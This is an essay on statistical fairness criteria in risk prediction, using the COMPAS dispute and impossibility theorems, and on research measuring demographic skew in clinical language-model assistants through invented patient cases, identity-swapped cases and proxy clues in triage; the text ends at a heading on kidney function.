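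A reviewer should also ask whether injustice caused the difference, but the answer alone doesn't decide whether the assistant should use that difference. If a group has fewer recorded cases of a disease because it has less access to doctors, the records understate the true rate and the assistant should not rely on them. If a group has more asthma because the city built a motorway through its neighbourhood, the higher rate is real, and ignoring it would deny people treatment they need. The assistant can use that rate to offer more care, but it would add to the original injustice if it used the rate to predict that these patients will recover badly and then gave their places on a treatment programme to others.

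The reviewer needs to count who bears the errors, separately for each group, because an overall error rate can hide the kind of concentration that Red Cab suffered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. (There are several formal criteria for comparing errors between groups, and they can conflict.)

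Finally, it matters whether the person benefits when the assistant considers their group. A patient who hears about an extra test because of their ancestry gains an option they can turn down, while an applicant charged more because of their sex pays the insurer extra for no benefit. Where the benefit is doubtful, it may be possible to avoid using the group at all. The Encyclopedia gives the example of airports, which screen everyone's bags even though passengers are not equally likely to be carrying something forbidden. Similarly, a clinic with a cheap and harmless test can offer it to every patient.

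## Choosing among fairness criteria that cannot all be met

Once a reviewer has counted an assistant's errors separately for each group, somebody has to decide which of the figures should be equal. Researchers have proposed many criteria, and several of them conflict when base rates differ between groups. The best-known test case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates a defendant's likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10 and doesn't ask about race.

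In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests, counting a score of 5 or more as high risk. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020), 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants who were not arrested again had high-risk scores. Among those who were arrested again, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had low-risk scores. ProPublica called the tool biased. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, and other researchers confirmed that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. The two sides mostly disagreed about which comparison matters.

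Unequal error rates can lead to longer sentences for one group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers a court that gives everyone with a high-risk score the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. If the allowed range is 6 to 18 months, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve, on average, (0.449 − 0.235) × 12 ≈ 2.6 months longer than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

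### Six criteria

Suppose an assistant decides whether to recommend a test to a person. Let *Y* be 1 if the person needs the test and 0 if not, *R* be 1 if the assistant recommends it and 0 if not, *S* be the assistant's stated probability that the person needs it, *G* be the person's group, and *p*_G be the share of that group who need it.

- *Equal recommendation rates*, also known as statistical parity: the assistant recommends the test to the same share of each group. *P*(*R* = 1 | *G*) is the same for every *G*.
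- *Calibration within groups*: the stated probabilities are calibrated in each group taken separately. *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G*) = *s*.
- *Equal predictive value*: a recommendation is equally likely to be right in each group. *P*(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 1, *G*) is the same for every *G*.
- *Equal error rates*, or *equalised odds*: the false positive rate, *P*(*R* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*), is the same for every group, and so is the miss rate, *P*(*R* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G*). For stated probabilities, the usual version compares averages. People who need the test have the same average *S* in each group, and so do people who don't.
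- *Base rate tracking*: the difference between two groups' average stated probabilities equals the difference between their base rates. *E*(*S* | *G* = *a*) − *E*(*S* | *G* = *b*) = *p*_a − *p*_b.
- *Unchanged output under a counterfactual test*: for any case description *x*, the assistant gives the same answer whichever group the description names. *R*(*x*, *a*) = *R*(*x*, *b*).

These criteria differ in whether they let an assistant follow base rates. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B need the test. Base rate tracking requires the average stated probabilities to be 30 points apart. Calibration requires them to be 50% and 20%, because calibrated probabilities average to the base rate. Under equal recommendation rates, the assistant cannot recommend the test more often in group A.

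Equal error rates allow the groups' recommendation frequencies to differ, but normally by less than their base rates do. An assistant that recommends the test to 80% of the people who need it and 20% of those who don't will recommend it to 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 18 points compared with 30 between the base rates. Equal predictive value makes the recommendation frequencies proportional to the base rates if the miss rates are also equal, but otherwise does not determine them. The counterfactual test applies only to cases that are otherwise identical, so the groups' overall frequencies can differ as much as their other features justify.

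### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova proves one conflict with a short identity. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and let FNR be the miss rate (the false negative rate). The assistant then makes *Np*(1 − FNR) correct recommendations. If PPV is its predictive value, each correct recommendation comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV needless ones on average. Multiplying these gives the number of needless recommendations, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who don't need the test gives the false positive rate:

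FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. With a predictive value of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, 100 people from each group divide as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need the test | 50 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations | 40 | 16 |
| Needless recommendations | 10 | 4 |
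| People who do not need the test | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Equalising the false positive rates means giving up equal miss rates or equal predictive values. To lower group A's rate to 5% with the same predictive value, the assistant would have to miss 80% of the people in A who need the test. To raise group B's rate to 20% with the same miss rate, it would have to recommend the test to 16 people in B who don't need it, and B's predictive value would fall to 50%. The identity allows one narrow exception besides equal base rates and perfect prediction. If the assistant never recommends the test to someone who doesn't need it, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the miss rates can be equal too.

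In the COMPAS data, the two-year reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If the score had equal predictive values and miss rates for both groups, this gap in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times as high. Chouldechova still found large differences in error rates with a stricter cutoff, where only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

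A similar conflict affects stated probabilities. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a tool can satisfy both calibration within groups and the version of equal error rates that compares average scores only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts every case perfectly. A tool that approximately satisfies both criteria must be close to one of these two situations. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including a doctor's judgement.

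Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that the weaker criterion of base rate tracking leads to the same conflict. Let *f*⁺ be the average stated probability among people who don't need the test, and let 1 − *f*⁻ be the average among those who do. A group's overall average is then

*E*(*S* | *G*) = (1 − *p*_G) *f*⁺ + *p*_G (1 − *f*⁻) = *f*⁺ + *p*_G (1 − *f*⁺ − *f*⁻)

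Under equal error rates, *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ are the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

*E*(*S* | *G* = *a*) − *E*(*S* | *G* = *b*) = (*p*_a − *p*_b)(1 − *f*⁺ − *f*⁻)

Base rate tracking requires the difference between the groups' average probabilities to equal *p*_a − *p*_b. If the base rates differ, this is possible only when *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ are both zero, which means perfect prediction. For example, if *f*⁺ and *f*⁻ are both 0.3, groups with base rates of 50% and 20% get average probabilities of 50% and 38%. Because calibration implies base rate tracking, this argument also proves the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Stewart and colleagues show that the conflict remains if base rate tracking compares ratios instead of differences.

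### Whether unequal errors are unfair

One way out is to deny that all of these criteria are requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and who then go at random to one of two rooms. A program reads each label, states that chance, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. This seems perfectly fair to the people in both rooms. Suppose 12 people in room A have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance, while in room B, 10 have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. If the coins land as often as their labels imply, half of the people in each room get heads. Yet most of the criteria fail:

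| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People for whom the program predicts heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average stated probability | 50% | 50% |

The program makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups must hold in this setup. Base rate tracking is not on his list, but it must hold too, since calibration implies it. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though failing one of them may be evidence that something is unfair.

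Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, are sympathetic to the objection that real tools never know a person's objective chance of reoffending, which may make the coin example a different kind of problem. Hedden acknowledges the difference but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. This is convincing on the question of necessity, but a medical assistant's cases can look hard to predict for two reasons. The patients in one group may really be borderline, as in room B, or the clinic may have kept poorer records for them. If the records are the reason, the unequal errors are a fault that somebody could fix, and checking the assistant's calibration would not reveal it.

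Hedden also describes a conflict between calibration and ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A program can be calibrated within each room only if it uses the room. Likewise, an assistant that passes a counterfactual test can't be calibrated for two groups whose risks differ for reasons that don't appear in the notes. Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore the group, if one of the two has to go. (Whether it is acceptable to judge a person by their group's statistics at all is a separate dispute.)

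Long argues against equal false positive rates. In his example, the organisers of a caving trip must exclude people over six feet tall, but they know only the length of each person's stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. They might wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who are short enough (50%) and 20 of the 100 women who are (20%). To equalise these rates, they would need a stricter stride limit for women than for men. A woman might then have to stay behind while a man who is equally likely to be too tall could go. In court, equal false positive rates would mean detaining some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same risk.

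Long adds that requiring equal false positive rates would hurt black defendants if a high score brought a benefit. For example, a programme that gave money to people at high risk of a new arrest would have to set a higher threshold for black applicants. He concludes that fairness depends on setting thresholds that give proper weight to each person's interests, which equal false positive rates don't measure. His argument is strong when the stated risks are equally well founded. But he goes slightly too far in claiming that a calibrated tool with a single threshold must have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. If the tool predicted everyone in that group perfectly, it would have no false positives there.

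In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) responds to the COMPAS dispute by separating belief from action. Equal predictive value helps a judge decide what to believe about a person with a given score. She thinks error rates are more relevant to fairness, which usually concerns how to treat that person. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives because choosing a threshold involves a judgement about which mistake is worse. If a tool's errors are mostly false positives for one group and mostly false negatives for another, its developers may have weighed the two mistakes differently for each group, or the data may reflect an earlier injustice.

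In her invented example, a disease test has almost the same predictive value for two groups, 75% for Greens and 76% for Blues. But its false positive rate is 59% for Greens and 8% for Blues, and its miss rate is 9% for Greens and 58% for Blues. COMPAS showed a milder version of this pattern. Its false positive rate was 1.6 times its miss rate for black defendants and about half its miss rate for white defendants.

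Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. It further depends on whether one compares numbers of errors or error rates. In the table for groups A and B, the assistant makes 10 needless recommendations and 10 misses in group A, and 4 of each in group B, so the ratio of the numbers is 1 in both groups. The ratio of the rates is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

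She prefers to make the tool more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race to decide which other facts to rely on. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black defendants. She argues that US law allows more of this than many developers assume. A tool built this way could fail a counterfactual test even though it makes fewer mistakes about both groups, so failing the test is not always a sign of unfairness.

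### The case for base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends the criterion he introduced in 2022, that the gap between two groups' average scores should be neither larger nor smaller than the gap between their base rates. A tool that makes the gap larger exaggerates the difference between the groups. Making it smaller can also be unfair. If women reoffend much less often than men, for instance, a tool that gives both sexes similar scores is unfair to women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the requirement that the gap be no smaller, since treating people with different risks alike is sometimes fair, as with airport screening. This is a good objection to a rule about how to treat people but a weaker one to a rule about stated probabilities, because an airport can screen everyone and still estimate that some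 passengers are riskier than others.

Base rate tracking also allows errors that calibration rules out. Stewart and colleagues describe a tool that gives average risk scores of 5/6 and 1/2 to groups with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. Both averages are too high by 1/6, but the tool satisfies base rate tracking because the gap between the averages matches the gap between the base rates. A tool that gave high scores to healthy people and low scores to sick ones could also satisfy it, because base rate tracking ignores how a tool ranks people within a group.

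*Reevaluating COMPAS*, which Eva co-wrote, measured in four ways how far COMPAS's average scores for different ethnic groups depart from their reoffending rates, and found significant departures each time. This is compatible with the finding that COMPAS is calibrated, because it is calibrated only in a weaker sense than the one that implies base rate tracking. Defendants with the same score reoffend at similar rates whatever their race, but a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

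The result therefore depends on how one converts scores into probabilities. If a score of 8 is converted to the share of all defendants with that score who reoffended, the converted scores will closely track base rates, because that share is about the same for both races. A large departure from base rates has to come from a different conversion, such as reading 8 as 80%. The finding is a good reason not to read COMPAS scores directly as probabilities, but it doesn't show that judges who know the actual reoffending rate for each score would overestimate the risk of one race.

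Nielsen and Stewart propose a weaker criterion, *spanning*, that is compatible with equal error rates. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. A tool fails if 25% of a group reoffend but everyone in the group has a score above 25%. In one of their examples, one third of the first group and two thirds of the second have the trait. Everyone with the trait scores 2/3, and everyone without it scores 1/3. Both base rates lie within the range of scores. People with the trait have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it.

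The tool in that example separates the two kinds of people perfectly, which real tools can't do, but the tool in another of their examples makes mistakes and still meets both criteria. Spanning is a weak criterion because a tool can satisfy it by giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. Nielsen and Stewart reply that such careless scores would probably make the error rates unequal, and that they never meant spanning to be sufficient by itself. But spanning would rule out almost nothing for a medical assistant whose stated probabilities range from 1% to 99%.

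### Arrests are not crimes

Most of these criteria compare an assistant's output with a recorded outcome, and the record may be biased. Hellman notes that data on reoffending count arrests, not offenses. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police watch one group more closely and catch 75% of its reoffenders, compared with 50% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A score calibrated to these records will be higher, on average, for the more closely watched group, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

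Uneven monitoring also distorts measured error rates, because some apparent false positives in the less closely watched group are people who reoffended without getting caught. Equal recommendation rates and the counterfactual test avoid this problem because neither uses the recorded outcome.

Arrest statistics can reflect whom police choose to arrest as well as who breaks the law. In the 1970s, Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with statistics on arrests for drunk driving. In *Craig v. Boren*, Justice Brennan doubted these figures because police might arrest reckless young men while their female counterparts were "chivalrously escorted home". Some scholars propose training risk tools only on arrests for violent crime, because biased policing may distort those records less. A hospital can measure each group's rate more reliably than a court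 can, because it can test a random sample of the group.

Ordinary mistakes in the data also affect some criteria more than others. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the predictive values but barely affected the false positive and miss rates. The correction therefore doesn't undermine ProPublica's main complaint, which was about those error rates, but anyone who compares scores with base rates needs the corrected data.

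### One person, many groups

Supporters of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose an assistant estimates a 30% risk of a disease for some patients, and 30% of the men and 30% of the women among them have it. But in both sexes, half of these patients are over 60 and have a true rate of 50%, while the younger half have a rate of 10%. The score is calibrated for men and for women, but it is far too low for a woman of 70. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because the people a tool is wrong about can always be defined as a group.

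Other criteria have the same problem. In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Stewart (2024) asks what each one would require if it held for every possible grouping. Calibration would require perfect prediction, and so would base rate tracking as long as some people have the trait and others don't. Equal error rates would require only that people with the same outcome get the same score. Even a tool that gave all sick patients one score and all healthy patients a higher one would meet that requirement. Stewart thinks such ideals can help in choosing between criteria. They are less useful for judging real tools, which are far from perfect whichever criterion their developers prefer.

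A reviewer has to choose which groups to check, and small samples soon limit the choice. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. With 2,000 patients, each combination has 50 people on average, of whom 10 are ill if the base rate is 20%. A miss rate of 20% measured on 10 people is uncertain by about 25 percentage points in either direction. It makes sense to check the large groups separately, and then only the combinations where there is a specific reason for concern.

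Comparing individuals could avoid this choice. One proposal Eva discusses requires a tool to give similar scores to similar people. But somebody has to define similarity, and if another algorithm does it, that algorithm may be unfair too. The Encyclopedia describes Fabian Beigang's proposal to compare matched pairs of people who are alike except for their group. Matching on the features that predict the outcome should bring the base rates closer together, which would ease the conflict between equal predictive value and equal error rates.

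Some philosophers doubt that such matching is possible for race or sex, because features such as income or choice of degree may be part of what it means to belong to the group. The same doubt applies to a counterfactual test, such as replacing "white" with "Black" in a patient's notes. An assistant whose advice stays the same may still respond to other details associated with race, such as an address.

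### From risk scores to recommendations

COMPAS predicts one outcome, whereas an assistant may choose among physiotherapy, an injection and surgery. The criteria carry over if one considers each option in turn and lets *Y* = *k* mean that option *k* is right for the patient. Calibration then applies to the stated probability of each option. Equal error rates must cover every kind of mistake, so *P*(*R* = *j* | *Y* = *k*, *G*) must be the same across groups for every pair of options *j* and *k*. This matters because some mistakes are worse than others. For a patient who needs surgery, an injection may be much better than no treatment.

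Chouldechova's identity holds for each option against all the others, so the conflict arises wherever an option's base rate differs between groups. For the same reason, equal recommendation rates can be harmful even when an assistant knows exactly what each patient needs. Suppose the right treatments for 100 patients from each of two groups are these:

| | Physiotherapy | Injection | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
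| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group B | 70 | 20 | 10 |

To recommend each treatment equally often in both groups, the assistant would have to make the wrong recommendation for at least 20 of the 200 patients.

For treatments, nobody can observe *Y* directly, so a reviewer may have to use an expert panel's choices instead. The error rates then measure disagreement with the panel and include any bias the experts have.

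The choice of criterion should depend on the task and on who suffers from a mistake:

| Task | Criterion to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the probability of a disease or a verdict | Calibration within groups | Users will take the figure at face value |
| Recommending a helpful test or treatment | Equal miss rates | People whom the assistant misses go without help |
| Recommending a burden, such as detention or a fraud inquiry | Equal false positive rates | People whom the assistant wrongly flags bear the harm |
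| Sharing out jobs or places on a course | Equal recommendation rates | Law or policy may call for equal shares |
| Advice on which group membership has no bearing | Unchanged output under a counterfactual test | Any change is an error |

Chouldechova likewise considers equal recommendation rates suitable for employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Base rate tracking is a useful quick check on stated probabilities when there are too few cases to test calibration at every level, but a tool can pass it without being calibrated.

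When miss rates or false positive rates differ between groups, the reviewer should look for the cause before changing thresholds. If the assistant misses more patients in one group because their notes are incomplete, the hospital should improve the notes. If the notes are equally good and the group has more borderline cases, forcing the miss rates to match would mean treating patients with the same risk differently. A separate threshold can still be right if a missed disease does more harm in one group, for example because its members are less likely to get a second appointment. The Encyclopedia attributes a similar view to Long, who would set different thresholds where the harm from errors differs.

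Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness measures can at most help diagnose a problem, and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. He notes that detaining people for crimes they have not committed might be unjust even if COMPAS showed no racial disparity. He also describes vendors who advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits but lack good evidence that it can predict job performance. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video raised the applicant's score in one such product. A medical assistant that recommended a useless treatment to every patient would recommend it at equal rates across groups and pass every counterfactual test, so a reviewer should check that the advice works before comparing how often each group receives it.

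## Judging skews in clinical assistants

Researchers usually look for skews in clinical assistants by asking a model to invent patients and counting what kinds of people it describes, or by giving it the same patient under different identities and comparing the advice. Estimates of kidney function raise a different problem, because doctors deliberately built a racial difference into the formula and later removed it. Antibiotic choice depended mainly on local resistance, and psychotherapy advice on the strength of the trials, but in the cases below the main difficulty is deciding what a patient's race, sex or income should change.

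### Invented patients

When a medical school asks an assistant for practice cases of a disease, the reference frequency is each demographic group's share of the real patients with that disease. In 2024, Zack and colleagues compared GPT-4's invented cases with this reference for 18 conditions. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model received ten versions of the request for each condition, 100 times each, and the two models produced 36,000 cases in total. The requests specified a US population. For each group, the researchers subtracted its share of real US patients from its share of the invented ones.

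| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap for Black patients, in percentage points | +15 | +44 | +31 |
| Conditions where the gap for some racial group exceeded 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions where the gap for gender exceeded 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

For half of the conditions, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 points or more. It understated the share of Hispanic patients by a median of 14 points and of white patients by a median of 8. Both new models exaggerated the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients. The differences from real prevalence were statistically significant for all 18 conditions, but with 1,000 cases per condition, even small differences would be. The number of gaps above 20 points is therefore more informative.

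The results don't establish that reasoning makes the skew worse, because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning that model with the same requests. Both newer models date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases and found that it justified its choice of patients with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but never cited a figure. As with the rankings in *Cross-Care*, a high rate in a group does not imply a large share of the patients. Suppose a disease is twice as common among Black Americans, who are about 12% of the population, as among everyone else. Black patients are then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.88), or 21%, of all patients. The disease would have to be more than seven times as common among Black Americans for them to make up half. A model that uses the direction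 of a difference but not the sizes of the groups will therefore exaggerate the difference. This is a plausible explanation for the skew, but it is unproven, because the sample was only 20 cases and the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

Chinese models skew in different directions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Lius above) compared 8,289 cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B invented by Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan with national surveys. Among real hypertension patients in China, 79.5% have little education. The share was 90.9% in Ernie's cases, 33.3% in Baichuan's and 17.8% in Qwen's. The three models presumably trained on much of the same Chinese text, so the text alone is unlikely to explain the 73-point spread. Each developer's data selection and post-training probably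 matter too.

### Whether a typical case is an error

Docking and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been describing a typical patient instead of drawing a representative sample. Nobody had asked for a representative sample, so it isn't obvious that the models made an error. A single case can't match a distribution, and a teacher who asks for one case of lupus can use one about a woman, since most lupus patients are women.

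But this defence works only if the invented patient is typical, and often the patient is not. DeepSeek-R1 overrepresented Black patients by as much as 81 percentage points. In that condition, they must have made up at least 81% of its cases and at most 19% of real ones. Ernie made 79.2% of its hypertension patients men, although most Chinese patients with hypertension are women. Qwen gave 92.4% of its hepatitis B patients a high level of education, compared with 22.2% of real patients. These patients fit a stereotype, or perhaps the kind of person who appears most often in text, so a teacher who asked for a typical case would not get one.

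Baichuan's cases fit the defence better. None of them described a patient from an ethnic minority, although minorities account for between 7.5% and 11.6% of real patients with the three diseases. Each case is defensible on its own, since most patients are Han Chinese. But if a school builds a library of 200 cases from separate requests, the library will contain no minority patients, while a representative one would contain roughly 15 to 23. The same happens if 200 teachers each ask for one case, and no teacher could notice the skew from a single case.

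Whether a skew is an error therefore depends on how the cases will be used. A single case can describe the most common kind of patient, but presenting an uncommon kind as typical is a distortion. A large set of cases with hardly any variety is also a distortion. The right proportions matter most in cases that will train another model, because nobody will look at them one by one.

A school may also have good reason to depart from real prevalence, such as including more men with lupus so that students learn to recognise it in them. But it should choose those proportions itself. Docking and colleagues suggest telling the model to follow epidemiological data, or showing it the cases it has already written, but they didn't test either. The first may fail when each case comes from a separate conversation, since models are then poor at drawing from a stated distribution. It would be more reliable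 to have an ordinary program draw each patient's race, sex and age from a table of real patients and put them in the request.

None of these results shows that the models diagnose badly. A model that describes most of its invented sarcoidosis patients as Black may still recognise the disease in a white patient. Docking and colleagues call for research on whether the skew affects clinical decisions.

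### The same patient with a different identity

When a doctor asks what to do for a patient, the assistant's advice should be judged against the option that would be best for that patient, given everything in the notes. Changing the patient's identity should change the advice only as far as it changes the likely benefits and harms, and for many complaints it changes neither.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of this kind by Omar and colleagues. They took 1,000 emergency department cases, wrote each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described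 as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients.

Healthcare Innovation reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically needed, but a later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gives the figure as a comparison with other groups. These two comparisons can produce very different ratios. Suppose doctors would refer 5% of patients, while a model refers 20% when the notes leave out sexual orientation and 30% when they describe the patient as gay. The model refers gay patients six times as often as doctors would, but only 1.5 times as often as it refers other patients, because it refers too many patients in both groups. Omar and colleagues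 compared the models' answers with both doctors' judgements and the models' own answers to cases that didn't mention an identity, and found differences either way, but the reported six- to sevenfold figure shouldn't be read as the effect of identity alone.

The direction of these effects varied in later studies. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 invented emergency cases, each in a neutral version and 33 versions that added a description of the patient. The models answered five yes-or-no questions ten times for each version, giving about 2 million answers. This time they were 7.7 percentage points less likely to refer homeless patients for mental health care, and 12.2 points less likely to refer Black transgender women. They recommended brain scans slightly more often for low-income patients (4 points),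 whereas the earlier study by Omar and colleagues had found more scans for high-income patients. But *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, which tested ten models on bowel complaints, again found higher odds of a recommended mental health assessment for Black transgender women (by a factor of 1.5) and Black homeless patients (1.63).

So the effect of an identity depends on the complaint, and perhaps on the models and the wording of the questions. A hospital has to run the test on the complaints its own assistant will handle, because it can't use a figure from one specialty to correct for the skew in another.

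### When a difference in risk could justify the change

Tessler and colleagues found smaller differences when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, and they suggest that structured, detailed notes may reduce bias. That is sensible advice, but the pattern doesn't show that the models were prejudiced. Correct use of base rates would produce it too, because the group matters less as the evidence about the person gets stronger. Suppose a condition has twice the odds in one group. If the findings are ambiguous, the probabilities might be 10% and 18%. After findings that are 100 times more likely with the condition than without it, they become 92% and 96%.

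The direction of the change is a better test. If mental illness is more common among homeless people, that base rate could explain a higher referral rate for them, but it could not directly explain a lower one. A lower rate might still be justified if dizziness in someone who sleeps on the street is more likely to come from dehydration or a head injury, which would make a psychological cause less likely. No similar reason is obvious for Black transgender women, so that result looks more like a distortion.

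The size of a change in recommendations can be misleading, because an assistant that refers patients above some risk threshold can turn a modest difference in risk into a large difference in referrals. With a threshold of 8%, the assistant refers no patients whose risk is 5%, but doubling their odds raises the risk to 9.5%, and it then refers all of them. A reviewer should therefore ask the assistant for its probability in each version of the case, convert both to odds, and compare the ratio with published data on the two groups. If the notes already contain some of the reasons why the groups differ, the ratio should be smaller than the published one.

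These invented examples show how the answer depends on the complaint:

| What changes in the case | Whether the advice should change |
|---|---|
| A man with lower abdominal pain becomes a 25-year-old woman | Yes. She may need a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can be fatal. |
| A straight patient with a sprained ankle becomes gay | No. Even if depression is more common among gay people, the ankle is no reason to assess it. |
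| A poor patient with a head injury becomes rich | No. The risk of bleeding in the brain is the same, although the patient may want to know what a scan costs. |
| A patient with an infected wound becomes homeless | Partly. The diagnosis stays the same, but the patient needs somewhere to keep the wound clean. |

A counterfactual test that treats every change as a fault would wrongly penalize an assistant for suggesting a pregnancy test only to women. Published work runs this risk too. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the three Chinese models 19 clinical cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Changing one of these significantly moved the experts' preferred diagnosis up or down the models' lists in 11 cases, and changing sex did so in eight. Some of those eight changes may have been correct, because the complaints included abdominal pain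 and chest pain, whose likely causes differ between men and women. The researchers had chosen complaints that they considered to have little connection with such characteristics. Checking whether the changes were correct would require doctors to rank the diagnoses separately for a man and a woman. The models also referred patients who were poor, uninsured or from a minority to another hospital more often, which no difference in risk would explain.

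The neutral version of a case can also mislead if it simply omits the trait being tested. Doctors tend to record a patient's sexual orientation or housing when they think it matters, so a model may treat the mention itself as a sign that the detail is relevant. Comparing "a gay man" with "a man" therefore measures the effect of being gay together with the effect of mentioning orientation at all. Using "a straight man" as the comparison separates the two effects only partly, because writers rarely mention that someone is straight.

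Instructions to avoid bias help to some extent. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the experiment by Omar and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues found that such instructions made other models worse at recognising real differences between groups, so a hospital that adds one should check that women with abdominal pain still get pregnancy tests.

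### Indirect clues in triage

An assistant can also respond to facts that correlate with a patient's race or income. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 220 real emergency visits. The model rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang then added a sentence about one of 32 background facts, such as insurance, language or how the patient arrived. Each sentence had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as having a regular doctor or not having one.

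For about three-quarters of the facts, the two versions produced significantly different average ratings. Some facts moved the rating in the same direction whichever version the model read. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. The shift could also come from adding any sentence at all, or from the model treating anything a nurse writes down as relevant. Adding a sentence about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the patient's coat, would help distinguish these explanations.

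Zhang meant to choose facts that should not affect urgency, but some of them plausibly should. A patient discharged from hospital less than two weeks ago may have a complication. In the sentence about arriving by ambulance, the patient also had trouble getting transport, and a delay can make an illness worse. By contrast, a recent release from jail is weak evidence of how soon someone with normal vital signs needs a doctor. Hospital records could settle many of these cases. If recently discharged patients were sicker than others with the same complaint and vital signs, the model is right to treat them as more urgent, to a degree that matches the size of the difference.

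Even a useful clue can disadvantage a group. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive by ambulance, and the model rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent. Suppose 40% of white patients and 30% of Black patients at some level of urgency come by ambulance, and the model rates those who do half a level higher. White patients are then rated 0.05 levels more urgent on average. This effect is small, but it is an error because the patients were equally urgent. A test that changed only the patient's stated race would miss it. The remedy is to check the ratings against later outcomes separately for each group, and to give the model better measures of severity so that it relies less on ambulance arrival.

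### Race in estimates of kidney function

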